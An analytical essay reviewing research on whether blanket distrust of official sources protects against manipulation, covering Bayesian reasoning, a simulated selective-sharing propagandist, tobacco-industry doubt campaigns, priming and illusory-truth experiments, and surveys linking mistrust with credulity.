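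A reader who always believes the opposite of what a government ministry says depends on it as completely as one who believes every word. Anyone who can get the ministry to deny a claim can make this reader believe it. Suppose a prankster invents a story that a government laboratory has lost its only vial of smallpox. A reporter asks the ministry for comment, the ministry denies the story, and the reader believes it. The next week the prankster spreads a rumour that the laboratory never lost the vial and staged a search for it. The ministry denies that too, so the reader now believes both that the vial was lost and that it wasn't. The ministry can also plant a belief by denying it.

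The rule about averages also means that if a denial raises a reader's belief, the absence of a denial has to lower it. Someone who treats a denial as proof and silence as proof of a cover-up breaks this rule, and no response could change his mind.

Believing the opposite of what a source says can sometimes be right. If a press office ignores cranks and issues denials only when a reporter is getting close to the truth, its denials are evidence for the claims it denies. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* gives the example of a pathological liar whose statements tend to be false. But a reader needs a record of the liar's statements to know this, and someone who distrusts everything rejects statements without one.

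The post makes a milder claim. Suppose a Mormon archaeologist announces evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, which many Mormons already believed. Her announcement is weak evidence, because someone with her beliefs might well have made it anyway. A reader who raised his estimate of the theory's probability on hearing the announcement should return to his earlier estimate, but go no lower.

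In the studies in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants believed a claim more after a reliable source made it and less after an unreliable source did, so they treated the unreliable source's word as evidence against the claim. They also rated a source as more reliable when it told them something they expected. A manipulator could use this by first telling people what they already believe. The simulated propagandist in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) also tries to convince a whole network that it has a high reputation, though it is never honest.

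### Arguments that convince whether or not they are true

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory about the ancient world. It seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they could not all be right.

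Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and that finding an argument in that field convincing was no evidence that it was true. A persuasive argument has a likelihood ratio near 1 for someone who can't judge it. If good writers could convince him of 95% of true theories and 90% of false ones, the ratio would be 1.06, and a theory he had given a 1% probability would stay at about 1% after he was convinced. He now agrees that such arguments make sense but refuses to change his mind. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness, and he thinks most people are right to practise it, because otherwise any persuasive speaker could convince them of anything.

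Alexander distrusts his own judgement of the arguments and keeps the professors' view. A blanket distruster does the reverse, though the two policies look a bit alike. Alexander's policy would not help someone who had discarded his priors. A likelihood ratio of 1.06 moves a reader only from 50% to 51%, which leaves him almost no basis for choosing between Velikovsky and the archaeologists.

Alexander admits that the policy protects bad beliefs as well as good ones. In some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird, so people there would use the same defence against it. He thinks that people without learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He bases the claim about terrorists on a study he doesn't name, so it is best treated as a guess. He limits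 his own refusal to "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about", which is sensible, though recognising such arguments takes some knowledge.

### A propagandist who shares only real studies

Fact-checking doesn't help against a propagandist who never publishes anything false. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates such a propagandist. In the simulation, a group of scientists compares two treatments. Treatment A is known to work half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the scientists don't know that, and each starts with a random degree of confidence in it. In every round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with their neighbours in a network. Everyone then updates their confidence by Bayes's rule.

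Policy makers do no research. They start out sceptical of B, with a prior below 50%, and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist who wants them to prefer A watches every scientist and passes on only the results that happen to favour A. He invents nothing and has no influence on the scientists. Even so, across many settings the scientists correctly settled on B while the policy makers became nearly certain of A.

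A propagandist can select honest studies that are misleading by chance. If B works 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of honest studies will show fewer than five successes and point the wrong way. With twenty scientists testing B, that makes about five misleading studies a round. On average, a policy maker would have to listen directly to about sixteen of the twenty scientists to cancel the effect of the propagandist's selection. Nine are enough if she counts each study only once, even when she hears of it from both the scientist and the propagandist. With a hundred trials per study, two scientists are enough even if she counts some studies twice, because large studies seldom point the wrong way.

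Adding more scientists does not help someone who still listens to the same few, since the extra studies mostly give the propagandist more to choose from. The same calculation applies to a reader who rejects established scientists as a class and follows one "independent" outlet, because he listens to none of the twenty scientists. Everything the outlet sends him may be real, in which case checking it would confirm that.

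Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run his own studies and publish only the ones he likes. He does best with the smallest studies possible. With a thousand trials to run, he could run a thousand studies of one trial each and publish the roughly 450 failures, whereas a single study of a thousand trials would almost certainly favour B. But sharing other people's results is often more effective and costs less. In a further version, a journalist reports one result for each side to be fair. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had passed on everything, and the balanced reporting never improved their beliefs.

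The model's real-life counterpart is the tobacco industry. In December 1953, after studies linked cigarettes to cancer, company heads agreed to use science to counter the findings. Their Tobacco Industry Research Committee sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers in 1954, although the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks. The industry also funded Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound work tied asbestos to lung cancer, because another cause of the disease made it easier to obscure the role of cigarettes. In a 1969 memo, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product", calling it the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

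A simulation can't show that this campaign delayed regulation. Smoking's place in the culture and the large amounts of money the companies gave politicians could also have delayed it. Weatherall and colleagues say their model shows a process that could occur, and rely on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway for evidence that it did.

The policy makers in the simulation believe each study they receive without asking why they received it. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a similar receiver, who weighs every displayed item carefully but does not consider how advocates selected it. A better reasoner would consider how likely each side was to show or withhold the item. With twenty ten-trial studies of B, the chance that at least one points the wrong way is 99.8%, so the fact that a propagandist has found one is almost no evidence. The reader needs to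 know how many studies the propagandist had to choose from.

Distrusting the propagandist would help here, and Weatherall and colleagues mention that policy makers might spot him because his results look statistically odd beside everyone else's. But they also cite earlier work by O'Connor and Weatherall in which some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources led to lasting polarisation. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) treats trust as a shared stock that people can use up. Each simulated person's choice of what to attend to changes the stock, which affects how much effort everyone else needs to use credible sources. The simulated societies could collapse, recover or polarise. If real trust behaves like this, one person's blanket distrust also makes careful reading harder for other people.

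### Whether ignorance means 50%

A prior of 50% is a strange choice for the reader who was meant to have no background beliefs. Suppose a warehouse burns down and ten people each had a motive to start the fire alone. If he gives each suspect a 50% probability of guilt, the probabilities add up to 500%. If he knows only that exactly one of them did it, he should give each suspect 10%. The same applies to claims about tap water, which might contain a sedative, a contraceptive, a tracking agent or just the usual chlorine. *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, a short page on LessWrong, points out that random answers to true-or-false questions are right half the time, but there are a million ways to get a theory wrong.

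If an ignorant reader considers a hundred rival accounts equally likely, each starts at 1%, and a memo with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises one of them to about 3%, the same probability the informed reader reached. Ignorance spread evenly over all the accounts is therefore much less dangerous than the original example suggests. The danger arises when someone else frames the question as "is there a sedative in the water or not?" and the reader treats the two answers as equally likely. By singling out the sedative from a hundred possibilities, that person has raised its probability from 1% to 50% without offering any evidence.

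Nobody has shown that blanket distrusters start at 50%. In the headline experiments that Pfänder and Altay pooled, ordinary participants leaned towards disbelief, which does not fit well with a habit of giving every new claim an even chance. A distruster might keep most of his beliefs about waterworks and change only his estimate of how often officials lie. If that raised his probability for the sedative story from 1% to 10%, the memo would raise it to 25%, and three copies mistaken for independent sources would raise it to 75%. So a shift much smaller than a full reset can still matter a lot when combined with another mistake.

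### When the accepted belief is wrong

The informed reader did well because her 1% prior was about right. In a country where official claims about the harvest are true 30% of the time, a loyal citizen might give each claim a 95% chance of being true. To bring her down to an even chance on a false claim, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, which would take three independent pieces with a ratio of 3 each. A neighbour who reset to 50% would need only one such piece to think the claim probably false. He is better off than she is, though someone who kept track of past harvests and started at 30% would be better off than either. The government doesn't have to design evidence to persuade the loyal citizen, because her prior is already above any threshold for belief she is likely to use.

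Evidence may not bring the two neighbours closer to agreement. *What people learn from punishment* reports that participants who scored higher on a scale of deference to authority were more inclined, before they saw any punishment, to think that an authority acted out of justice. They still thought so after it harshly punished an act that was only somewhat wrong. In simulations of four more punishments, the gap between people high and low on the scale either persisted or grew. Without reasoning badly, a trusting observer can take a harsh sentence as a sign that the act was worse than it looked, while a distrustful one can take it as a sign that the judge is cruel.

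Firm trust in an institution also helps anyone who can impersonate it. A reader who believes everything on the health ministry's letterhead will believe a convincing forgery.

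## Laboratory experiments on priming, repetition and distrust

Repetition can raise belief when a reader counts three copies of one memo as three sources, a mistake that someone could explain to him. It can also raise belief in a simpler way. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, even if that was only a few minutes earlier in the same experiment and they have learned nothing about it since. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

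Psychologists often study the effect of repetition alongside priming, the influence that an earlier stimulus has on how a person processes or judges a later one. A propagandist who could shift people's judgements with a few well-chosen words, or by repeating himself, would hardly need evidence. If distrust protects people from being fooled, it should weaken these effects, and several experiments suggest that it does. But some kinds of priming have proved much less reliable than others, so some of the effects that distrust appears to weaken may not exist.

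### Words that bring other words to mind

In a word-priming experiment, a person sees a string of letters and presses a key to show whether it is a real word. People recognise CAT slightly faster after seeing DOG than after seeing BUS. The usual explanation is that the mind stores concepts in a network and activity in one spreads to related ones, so seeing DOG makes CAT easier to recognise.

Hundreds of laboratories have directly replicated this kind of priming, according to *Priming of Social Distance?* (2012), which attributes the experiments' high statistical power mainly to the many measurements each participant supplies in every condition. The effect is small, however, and recognising a word slightly sooner is very different from believing something. *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project on 1,661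 English words in which people recognised a word 23 to 25 milliseconds faster when it was paired with a related one. The 2025 study itself found priming among 25,163 people across 19 languages, although the size of the effect varied between languages.

### The Donald task

Judgement priming would matter more to a propagandist. In 1979 the psychologists Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had people unscramble words into sentences. For some participants, most of the sentences described hostile acts. Everyone then read about a man called Donald, who behaved ambiguously. He turned away a salesman, refused to pay his rent until the landlord repainted his flat, and lied about having diabetes to avoid giving blood. The people who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about three points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10 than the others did, a very large difference for such a small cause.

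According to the original explanation, which Molden (2014) describes in *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology*, the sentences made the idea of hostility come to mind more easily, and readers then used that idea to interpret what Donald did. On a later account, people mistake a thought prompted by the sentences for their own reaction to Donald. Both explanations require that people not notice the influence. Molden notes that when people do recognise it, the effect often disappears or even reverses, which is one reason to expect that a suspicious person would escape it.

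Large replications have not reproduced the effect. In a 2018 project, 26 laboratories repeated the experiment and found a difference of 0.07 points, compared with about three in Srull and Wyer's study. Only one laboratory got a significant result. Critics could still object that most participants sat in lecture halls in groups of fifty or more, whereas the original participants came to a laboratory in groups of four to eight.

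McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021) met that objection in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*. Their 29 laboratories tested all participants in a laboratory setting. Each laboratory repeated the original procedure and also ran a version with its own sentences and story, which it had first tried out on local people. The original procedure, with 2,123 participants, gave a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, and the local versions, with 2,579, gave 0.05. Neither differed significantly from zero. McCarthy and colleagues advise researchers to stop spending money on this method. Their result doesn't rule out every form of judgement priming, but it removes the best-known evidence for it.

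### Primed behaviour and primed issues

In the late 1990s psychologists began to report that primes could change what people did as well as what they thought. They reasoned that a stereotype includes ideas about behaviour, so calling the stereotype to mind makes that behaviour more likely. In the most famous experiment, students who had unscrambled sentences with words about old age walked down a corridor more slowly afterwards. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated this in 2012, timing the walking with infrared sensors, and found slowing only when the experimenters expected it. This suggests that the experimenters had been influencing the participants.

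Other attempts to repeat priming studies also failed. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013) did not reproduce an influential study's finding that words about achievement made people perform better on a later task. *Priming of Social Distance?* did not reproduce the finding that plotting points far apart on a graph made people feel more distant from their families. However, a 2016 meta-analysis led by Evan Weingarten pooled 133 studies and found that incidental words shifted behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation. That average comes mostly from small published studies of a kind that later proved hard to repeat, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Molden cautions that "social priming" covers too many different effects to accept or reject as a group.

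Issue priming works through the news. In experiments that Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder published in 1982, people watched edited evening news broadcasts over several days. Those who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence then gave defence more weight when rating President Carter's overall performance. The stories changed the standard by which people judged him, without necessarily changing their view of his defence policy. Researchers first explained this, like the Donald effect, by which ideas came to mind most easily.

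Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick (2000), by contrast, found issue priming mainly among politically knowledgeable people who trusted the media, which suggests that they took heavy coverage as a sign that the issue was important. If so, distrust of the news would protect people from having the news set their standards, but it would not stop a trusted podcaster from setting them. Gabriel Lenz (2009) doubted that many of the classic cases involved priming at all. Using surveys that had interviewed the same people several times, he found that voters had often learned their preferred politician's position on the issue and then adopted it.

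### Why repeated statements seem truer

The illusory truth effect has a much better replication record than the Donald task. In the usual experiment, people first see a set of statements, often trivia that few of them would know, and may rate how interesting each one is. Later they judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The effect is how much truer they rate the repeated statements, on average, than the new ones.

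The leading explanation for why repetition makes a statement more believable is processing fluency, or how easy the statement feels to take in. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) adds that people notice the feeling of ease more than its source, so they also believe a claim more readily if it appears in a more legible colour. According to another explanation, referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and people judge a statement as true when those links form a coherent whole.

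Trusting claims that are easy to process can be reasonable. People mostly choose friends and newspapers they think are reliable, so a claim they have come across before may well be more likely to be true than a new one. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) makes this point and notes that advertisers can exploit the habit. People can also unlearn it. In experiments where participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, the illusory-truth effect reversed.

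The most recent meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The correction was necessary because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the subject reported a significant effect, more than one would expect even if the effect is real. The effect varied a great deal between studies. It was 0.41 for trivia and similar statements but 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people read headlines more warily.

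Repetition raised belief in true and false statements by amounts that did not differ significantly. In signal detection terms, it mostly lowers the threshold for accepting the repeated claim and does little to people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed some participants the same statements up to 27 times, and truth ratings kept rising. The second encounter added the most and each later one added less, so a propagandist gets most of the benefit early.

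*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) cites evidence that repetition reliably makes statements seem truer only when people judge repeated and new statements together, because a repeated statement must feel easier to process than others. Propagandists can't always meet this condition, since no single claim will stand out if everything a person hears is familiar.

Ye and colleagues also compared what happened when people first met the statements.

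| At the first encounter, participants... | Effect of repetition (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| read or heard the statements passively | 0.47 |
| did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| judged whether each statement was true | 0.10 |
| got no warning about false statements | 0.44 |
| got a general warning that some were false | 0.34 |
| got a sign that the particular statement was true | 0.70 |
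| got a sign that the particular statement was false | −0.18 |

Of these conditions, the general warning is closest to blanket distrust, and it made no significant difference once Ye and colleagues controlled for the studies' other features. Some individual experiments have found that warnings help, so the question remains open. Asking people to judge each statement worked much better, though the benefit seems to fade after about two days. Signs that a particular statement was false worked best, and on average they made repeated statements seem less true than new ones.

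Some of these signs concerned the source. Participants might learn, for example, that every statement in a female voice was false. In the 16 comparisons that used such signs, repeated statements from the unreliable source scored 0.73 standard deviations below new ones. Distrust of a known liar can cancel the effect of repetition, at least while people remember who said what. But this protects people only if the sign is right. An echo chamber leader who says that newspapers always lie is also giving followers a sign of falsehood, and it might work just as well against true reports.

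### What prior knowledge does and does not do

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested this with false statements such as one that called the short pleated skirt Scots wear a "sari". Participants who could correctly name the kilt when asked still rated such statements as truer if they had seen them before. They apparently didn't consult their knowledge when the statement felt familiar. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (2021) likewise reports that the effect appears for known and unknown information, and for plausible and implausible claims.

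*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims* found that even people who endorsed climate science rated sceptical claims as truer after repetition. In *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) cite earlier work showing that repetition also affects professional fact-checkers. Knowledge does seem to help some people sometimes. In one study they cite, older adults showed a smaller effect than younger adults for falsehoods they knew to be false, but not for unfamiliar ones.

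Knowledge also limits what a person ends up believing. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) tested 296 Americans on 36 conspiracy theories and 36 false trivia statements. An earlier study had found that repetition increased perceived truth about four times as much for trivia as for conspiracy theories. Bowes and Fazio suspected that this was because people found the conspiracy theories less plausible, so they paired each theory with a trivia statement that other people had rated as equally plausible.

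Repetition then raised the average rating of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and the average for trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between the two increases was not quite statistically significant. Both increases were small. A typical person who is sure that vaccines contain no mind-control devices may become a little less sure after seeing the claim several times, but will still reject it.

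Repetition can increase belief most for claims that seem neither obviously true nor obviously false. Background beliefs keep many claims out of this middle range. A person who throws out what schools and newspapers taught him moves more claims into it, where repetition can affect his beliefs more. This is an inference from the pattern, since Bowes and Fazio did not study such people, but it agrees with the probability models, in which resetting a prior to 50% caused most of the harm.

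Bowes and Fazio also gave participants a questionnaire on general belief in conspiracies. Repetition affected high scorers as much as it did other people, so their suspicion of powerful groups did not protect them. They also rated the false trivia as truer than other participants did, even though most of it had nothing to do with conspiracies. This looks like credulity that extends beyond politics. But all the trivia was false, so the experiment can't show whether high scorers were worse at telling true from false or more willing to accept any statement.

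The finding that suspicion makes no difference to repetition is itself uncertain, because experiments of this kind measure individuals badly. Zajdler and Schnuerch express the reliability of a person's score as

reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

where L is the number of repeated statements each person judges (with as many new ones), and γ compares the real differences between people with the random variation in one person's answers. With 36 statements of each kind, as in Bowes and Fazio's experiment, γ = 0.25 would give a reliability of 0.53, and γ = 0.1 would give only 0.15. In the second case, a true correlation of 0.30 between distrust and susceptibility would show up as about 0.12, even with a perfect measure of distrust. Testing more people would not solve this, because it would only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

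### Distrust and opposite ideas

The case that distrust protects people begins with a word-priming experiment by Yaacov Schul, Ruth Mayo and Eugene Burnstein in 2004. They showed participants prime words alongside a signal of trust or distrust, such as a face with wide or narrow eyes. When the signal was trustworthy, "dark" made it easier to recognise "night", as expected. When it was untrustworthy, "dark" made it easier to recognise "light". Although participants were not judging any claim, distrust seemed to prompt them to consider how things might be otherwise.

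Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2008), in *The value of distrust*, argued that distrust signals that a situation is not normal. A deceiver can predict how people usually think, so someone who suspects deception should depart from their usual thinking. This would help in unusual situations but not in ordinary ones, where the usual approach works best. In two experiments, people predicted outcomes from pairs of clues, much as an employer might predict job success from motivation and education. Most people expect both clues to count in a candidate's favour. Distrustful participants were more alert to less expected rules, such as education counting against the candidate. In a third experiment, people solved arithmetic puzzles made of matchsticks after studying a trustworthy or an untrustworthy face, and the result was similar.

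Five studies published together in 2015 extended the argument to judgement. Two measured distrust as a lasting trait, and the other three induced it. In all five, distrust blocked the influence of ideas that had just come to mind. The researchers used the Donald task, a test of the halo effect (the tendency to assume that a person with one good quality has others), a task on bodily sensations and a web advertisement. Mayo (2015) concluded in *Cognition is a matter of trust* that distrust also blocks stereotyping and the tendency to look for evidence that confirms one's first idea.

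The Donald result is uncertain because distrust can block hostile priming only if trusting people show it, and in the large replications hardly anyone did. Either the trusting participants in 2015 were unusually susceptible, or part of the contrast between the groups was chance. In *The Role of Source Trust in Priming* (Fialko, 2009), 156 undergraduates read the Donald story from either a reliable friend of his or a recent colleague prone to exaggeration, while words flashed on the screen too briefly to read. If anything, it was readers of the untrustworthy source whose ratings moved towards the flashed words. This student thesis had mostly weak results, so it doesn't refute the later studies, but it doesn't support them either. The 2004 experiment has a better foundation because word priming is well established, but the evidence that distrust reverses it comes from a small, overlapping group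 of researchers.

Posten and Gino (2021), in *How Trust and Distrust Shape Perception and Memory*, report nine studies in which trusting people remembered material less accurately than distrustful ones. In the first, trusting people were also more likely to accept misinformation. Posten and Gino tested the explanation that trust makes people notice similarities between items, which makes the items harder to tell apart in memory. On a recognition test, people in a neutral condition did about as well as distrustful ones, so trust seems to have harmed memory there, while distrust doesn't seem to have improved it.

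Readers may question the data because Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in other papers, a finding she disputes. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who collected their data, Ann-Christin Posten states that Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of the nine studies. The site does not show whether the raw data are available.

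### Testing one's own idea

The clearest evidence that distrust can improve reasoning comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960. The experimenter says that the numbers 2-4-6 follow a rule, and participants try to discover it by proposing other series. Most guess "add two each time" and test series such as 8-10-12, which the experimenter marks as correct. They grow confident in their guess, but the actual rule is any series of increasing numbers. They can find this out only by trying a series that breaks their own rule, such as 8-10-18, which the experimenter also marks as correct.

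Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2014), in *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, first gave this puzzle to an Israeli online panel and analysed the results of 347 people. Participants had already answered six questions about how much they trusted other people. Among the least trusting quarter, 69% tried at least one series that broke the rule they had in mind, compared with 49% of the most trusting quarter. Of those who tried such a series, 17% found the right rule, while 1% of the others did.

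The least trusting people still did not solve the puzzle significantly more often, perhaps because any benefit was too small for the study to detect. If the share who ran the useful kind of test was 20 percentage points higher among them, and the test raised the chance of success by 16 percentage points, their success rate should be about three points higher. That is about three more people in a group of ninety, so the result is compatible with a small benefit or with none.

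In the second experiment, Mayo and colleagues showed 40 students a single face, supposedly for a memory test, and presented the puzzle as a way to fill the time. They excluded two students who had found the trustworthy face deceptive. Of the 20 who saw an untrustworthy face, 12 (60%) tried to break their own rule, compared with 3 of the 18 (17%) who saw a trustworthy one. Six students in the distrust group and one in the trust group found the right answer, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .052). With groups this small, two or three students behaving differently would have changed the results considerably.

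Distrust didn't make the students' first ideas more original. All 20 in the distrust group started with the obvious rules, "add two" or "even numbers", while four in the trust group thought of something else. But distrust made students more willing to question their own idea once they had it. People did the opposite in Edwards and Smith's experiment, attacking the arguments they disliked and sparing their own. However, people have little attachment to a guess about three numbers, and they may not treat a political belief the same way.

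This approach also suits the puzzle because the true rule is much broader than the obvious guess. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that it is often sensible to test cases one expects to fit. If the real rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", a person who guessed "add two" could have found the error by trying 3-5-7, which fits the guess. Mayo and colleagues accept that distrust should help only where the first thought is likely to mislead, and that it can do harm elsewhere, such as in negotiations.

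### Telling liars from truth-tellers

Distrust may make people worse at spotting lies, even though that is its most obvious use. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) asked 93 students to watch eight videos of people being questioned about a theft of 100 dollars. All of the people denied taking the money, but half had taken it. Some students narrowed their eyes while watching, which was meant to induce distrust, and others widened their eyes, which was meant to induce trust. In a second experiment, 54 students each watched one silent video of a person describing a film truthfully or falsely. This experiment added a group with no instructions about their eyes. The table gives the average ratings of deceitfulness on a scale from 1 to 7.

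| Viewers' eyes | Liars (first experiment) | Truth-tellers (first experiment) | Liars (second experiment) | Truth-tellers (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed (distrust) | 3.27 | 4.15 | 3.19 | 5.31 |
| Widened (trust) | 4.22 | 3.27 | 3.05 | 2.89 |
| No instruction | – | – | 3.86 | 3.63 |

In both experiments, the distrustful viewers thought the truth-tellers were more deceitful than the liars. This is a failure of discernment, since a shift in threshold would only have made them rate everyone as more dishonest.

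Stel and colleagues propose that distrust makes people think harder, and that thinking harder makes them rely on mistaken ideas about how liars behave. Most people believe that liars look away, blink and fidget, but liars and truth-tellers differ little in these behaviors. When distrustful viewers in the second experiment gave reasons for their judgments, they mentioned more of these false signs for a truth-teller (1.75 on average) than for a liar (0.75). Relying on useless signs alone would only make viewers guess at random. To be consistently wrong, they would need a sign that misleads them, and hand movements may be one. Many people expect liars to gesture more, but liars tend to keep their hands stiller because they are trying to control themselves. The false signs accounted for only part of the effect.

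This result may not be reliable. The second experiment had about nine people in each of its six groups and used only four videos, so the result may depend on how the few people filmed happened to look. The first experiment was larger, but its trusting viewers did surprisingly well for a task in which people normally do little better than chance. Doubts about behaviour priming also apply to this method. A pilot study with 24 people gives only weak support for the idea that squinting makes a person distrustful. Those who narrowed their eyes gave photographed strangers an average trust rating of 3.90 out of 7, against 4.64 for those who widened them.

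Earlier work on suspicion gives a milder picture. Stel and colleagues report that findings conflict, but that suspicion often makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths, as a stricter threshold for belief would. They distinguish suspicion, in which a person is unsure of someone's motives and looks for more information, from distrust, in which the person already expects the worst and has less reason to look. If that is right, a distrustful person may never learn that a speaker was honest, whereas a suspicious one might.

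### Brief suspicion and lasting distrust

Because the experimenters randomly assigned the faces people saw, they can conclude that distrust caused the change in thinking, which surveys usually can't show. If the results hold up, distrust doesn't always make people reason worse, and the strong claim that any distrust raises credulity is false. Stel and colleagues' findings leave open the possibility that distrust harms discernment in some tasks, such as judging a stranger's honesty from a video.

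The students in Mayo's experiment distrusted a face but still believed the experimenter. When they were told that 8-10-18 fitted the rule, they accepted this, and some gave up their first idea. Someone who also distrusted the experimenter could have dismissed the answer and kept the wrong rule. The test is useful only to a person who will accept a correction from somebody.

These experiments also gave participants no alternative authority to turn to, such as a friendly stranger who claimed to know the real rule. Because of this, and because the distrust lasted only a few minutes, they can't show whether people become strict with established sources and lax with outsiders, as the narrow version of the claim holds. An experimenter could test that by making participants distrust one adviser and then measuring how readily they accept bad advice from another.

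Duration may also matter because, in *The value of distrust*, the benefit comes from a signal that something is unusual, which makes people abandon their habitual way of thinking. A person who has distrusted officials for twenty years may no longer get that signal. "They are lying" is already his habitual thought, so distrust may not prompt him to consider that the ministry is right this time. The low-trust panel members in Mayo's first experiment tested their own guesses more often even though they saw no face, which suggests that some benefit lasts. But their questionnaire asked whether most people are trustworthy, which is different from distrusting institutions.

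Lasting distrust might also leave people with less practice at spotting lies. The sociologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that people who distrust others avoid situations in which someone could deceive them, and so never learn what deception looks like. Nancy Carter and Mark Weber tested this in 2010 with eight videos of simulated job interviews, half of which contained lies. People who generally trusted others detected the lies better than people who did not. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who is good at spotting liars takes less risk by trusting people.

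## Surveys comparing mistrust with credulity

Experimenters can make people distrustful for a few minutes, but surveys can reach people who have been distrustful for years. If distrust protects people, the most mistrustful respondents should be the hardest to fool. If distrust makes people easier to manipulate, those respondents should also score high on credulity, or at least believe more falsehoods.

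### The questionnaire

Psychologists based mainly at University College London developed the Epistemic Trust, Mistrust and Credulity Questionnaire. The original version has 15 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). People score higher on trust if they agree that they find information easier to absorb when it comes from someone who knows them well. They score higher on mistrust if they agree that people who put too much faith in what others tell them are likely to get hurt, and higher on credulity if they agree that they are "easily persuaded" in conversation, even against their earlier beliefs.

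Campbell, Delamain and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the Revised Epistemic Trust, Mistrust and Credulity Questionnaire*, gave a new version of the questionnaire to 525 British adults and kept the 18 statements that worked best. Mistrust and credulity correlated at 0.59. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 70 of every 100 people in the more mistrustful half are also in the more credulous half, compared with 50 if the two traits were unrelated. Trust, meaning readiness to learn from others, had no significant correlation with self-reported credulity.

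Part of the overlap may come from the wording. One statement written to measure credulity, about often not knowing what to think of what someone is saying, fitted mistrust just as well. Another statement in the original questionnaire counted having misjudged whom to believe and "been taken advantage of" as a sign of credulity, but someone who has learned from that experience may now be very hard to fool. Campbell and colleagues dropped that statement, and the correlation was still 0.59 without it.

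General distress could also produce the overlap, since unhappy people may agree with any gloomy description of themselves. Campbell and colleagues found that features of borderline personality disorder, such as unstable emotions and troubled relationships, correlated at 0.54 with mistrust and 0.48 with credulity. Holding those features constant would reduce the correlation between mistrust and credulity from 0.59 to about 0.45, so this kind of distress probably explains some but not most of the link.

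Some people are mistrustful without being credulous. Campbell and colleagues also sorted participants by how they behave in close relationships. The 67 people in the "dismissing" group, who avoid closeness without worrying much about rejection, were more mistrustful than the secure group but no more credulous. The "fearful" group, who avoid closeness and do worry about rejection, scored high on both. People who distrust others calmly may therefore be less credulous than those who distrust them anxiously, though the dismissing group was small.

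### Mistrust, credulity and false headlines

The questionnaire records what people think of themselves, so it needs checking against what they actually believe. Tanzer, Campbell and colleagues (2024) did this in *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy*, which reports two studies of British adults (705 people in the first, 502 in the second). Participants rated the accuracy of 20 politically neutral headlines, some real and some fake. Each person's discernment score was their standardised rating of the real headlines minus their standardised rating of the fake ones.

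The table gives the regression coefficients for each trait, with the other traits held constant. A coefficient of −0.14 means that a person one standard deviation higher on the trait scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on the outcome.

| Outcome | Credulity, first study | Mistrust, first study | Credulity, second study | Mistrust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
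| Rating fake headlines as accurate | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Rating real headlines as accurate | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

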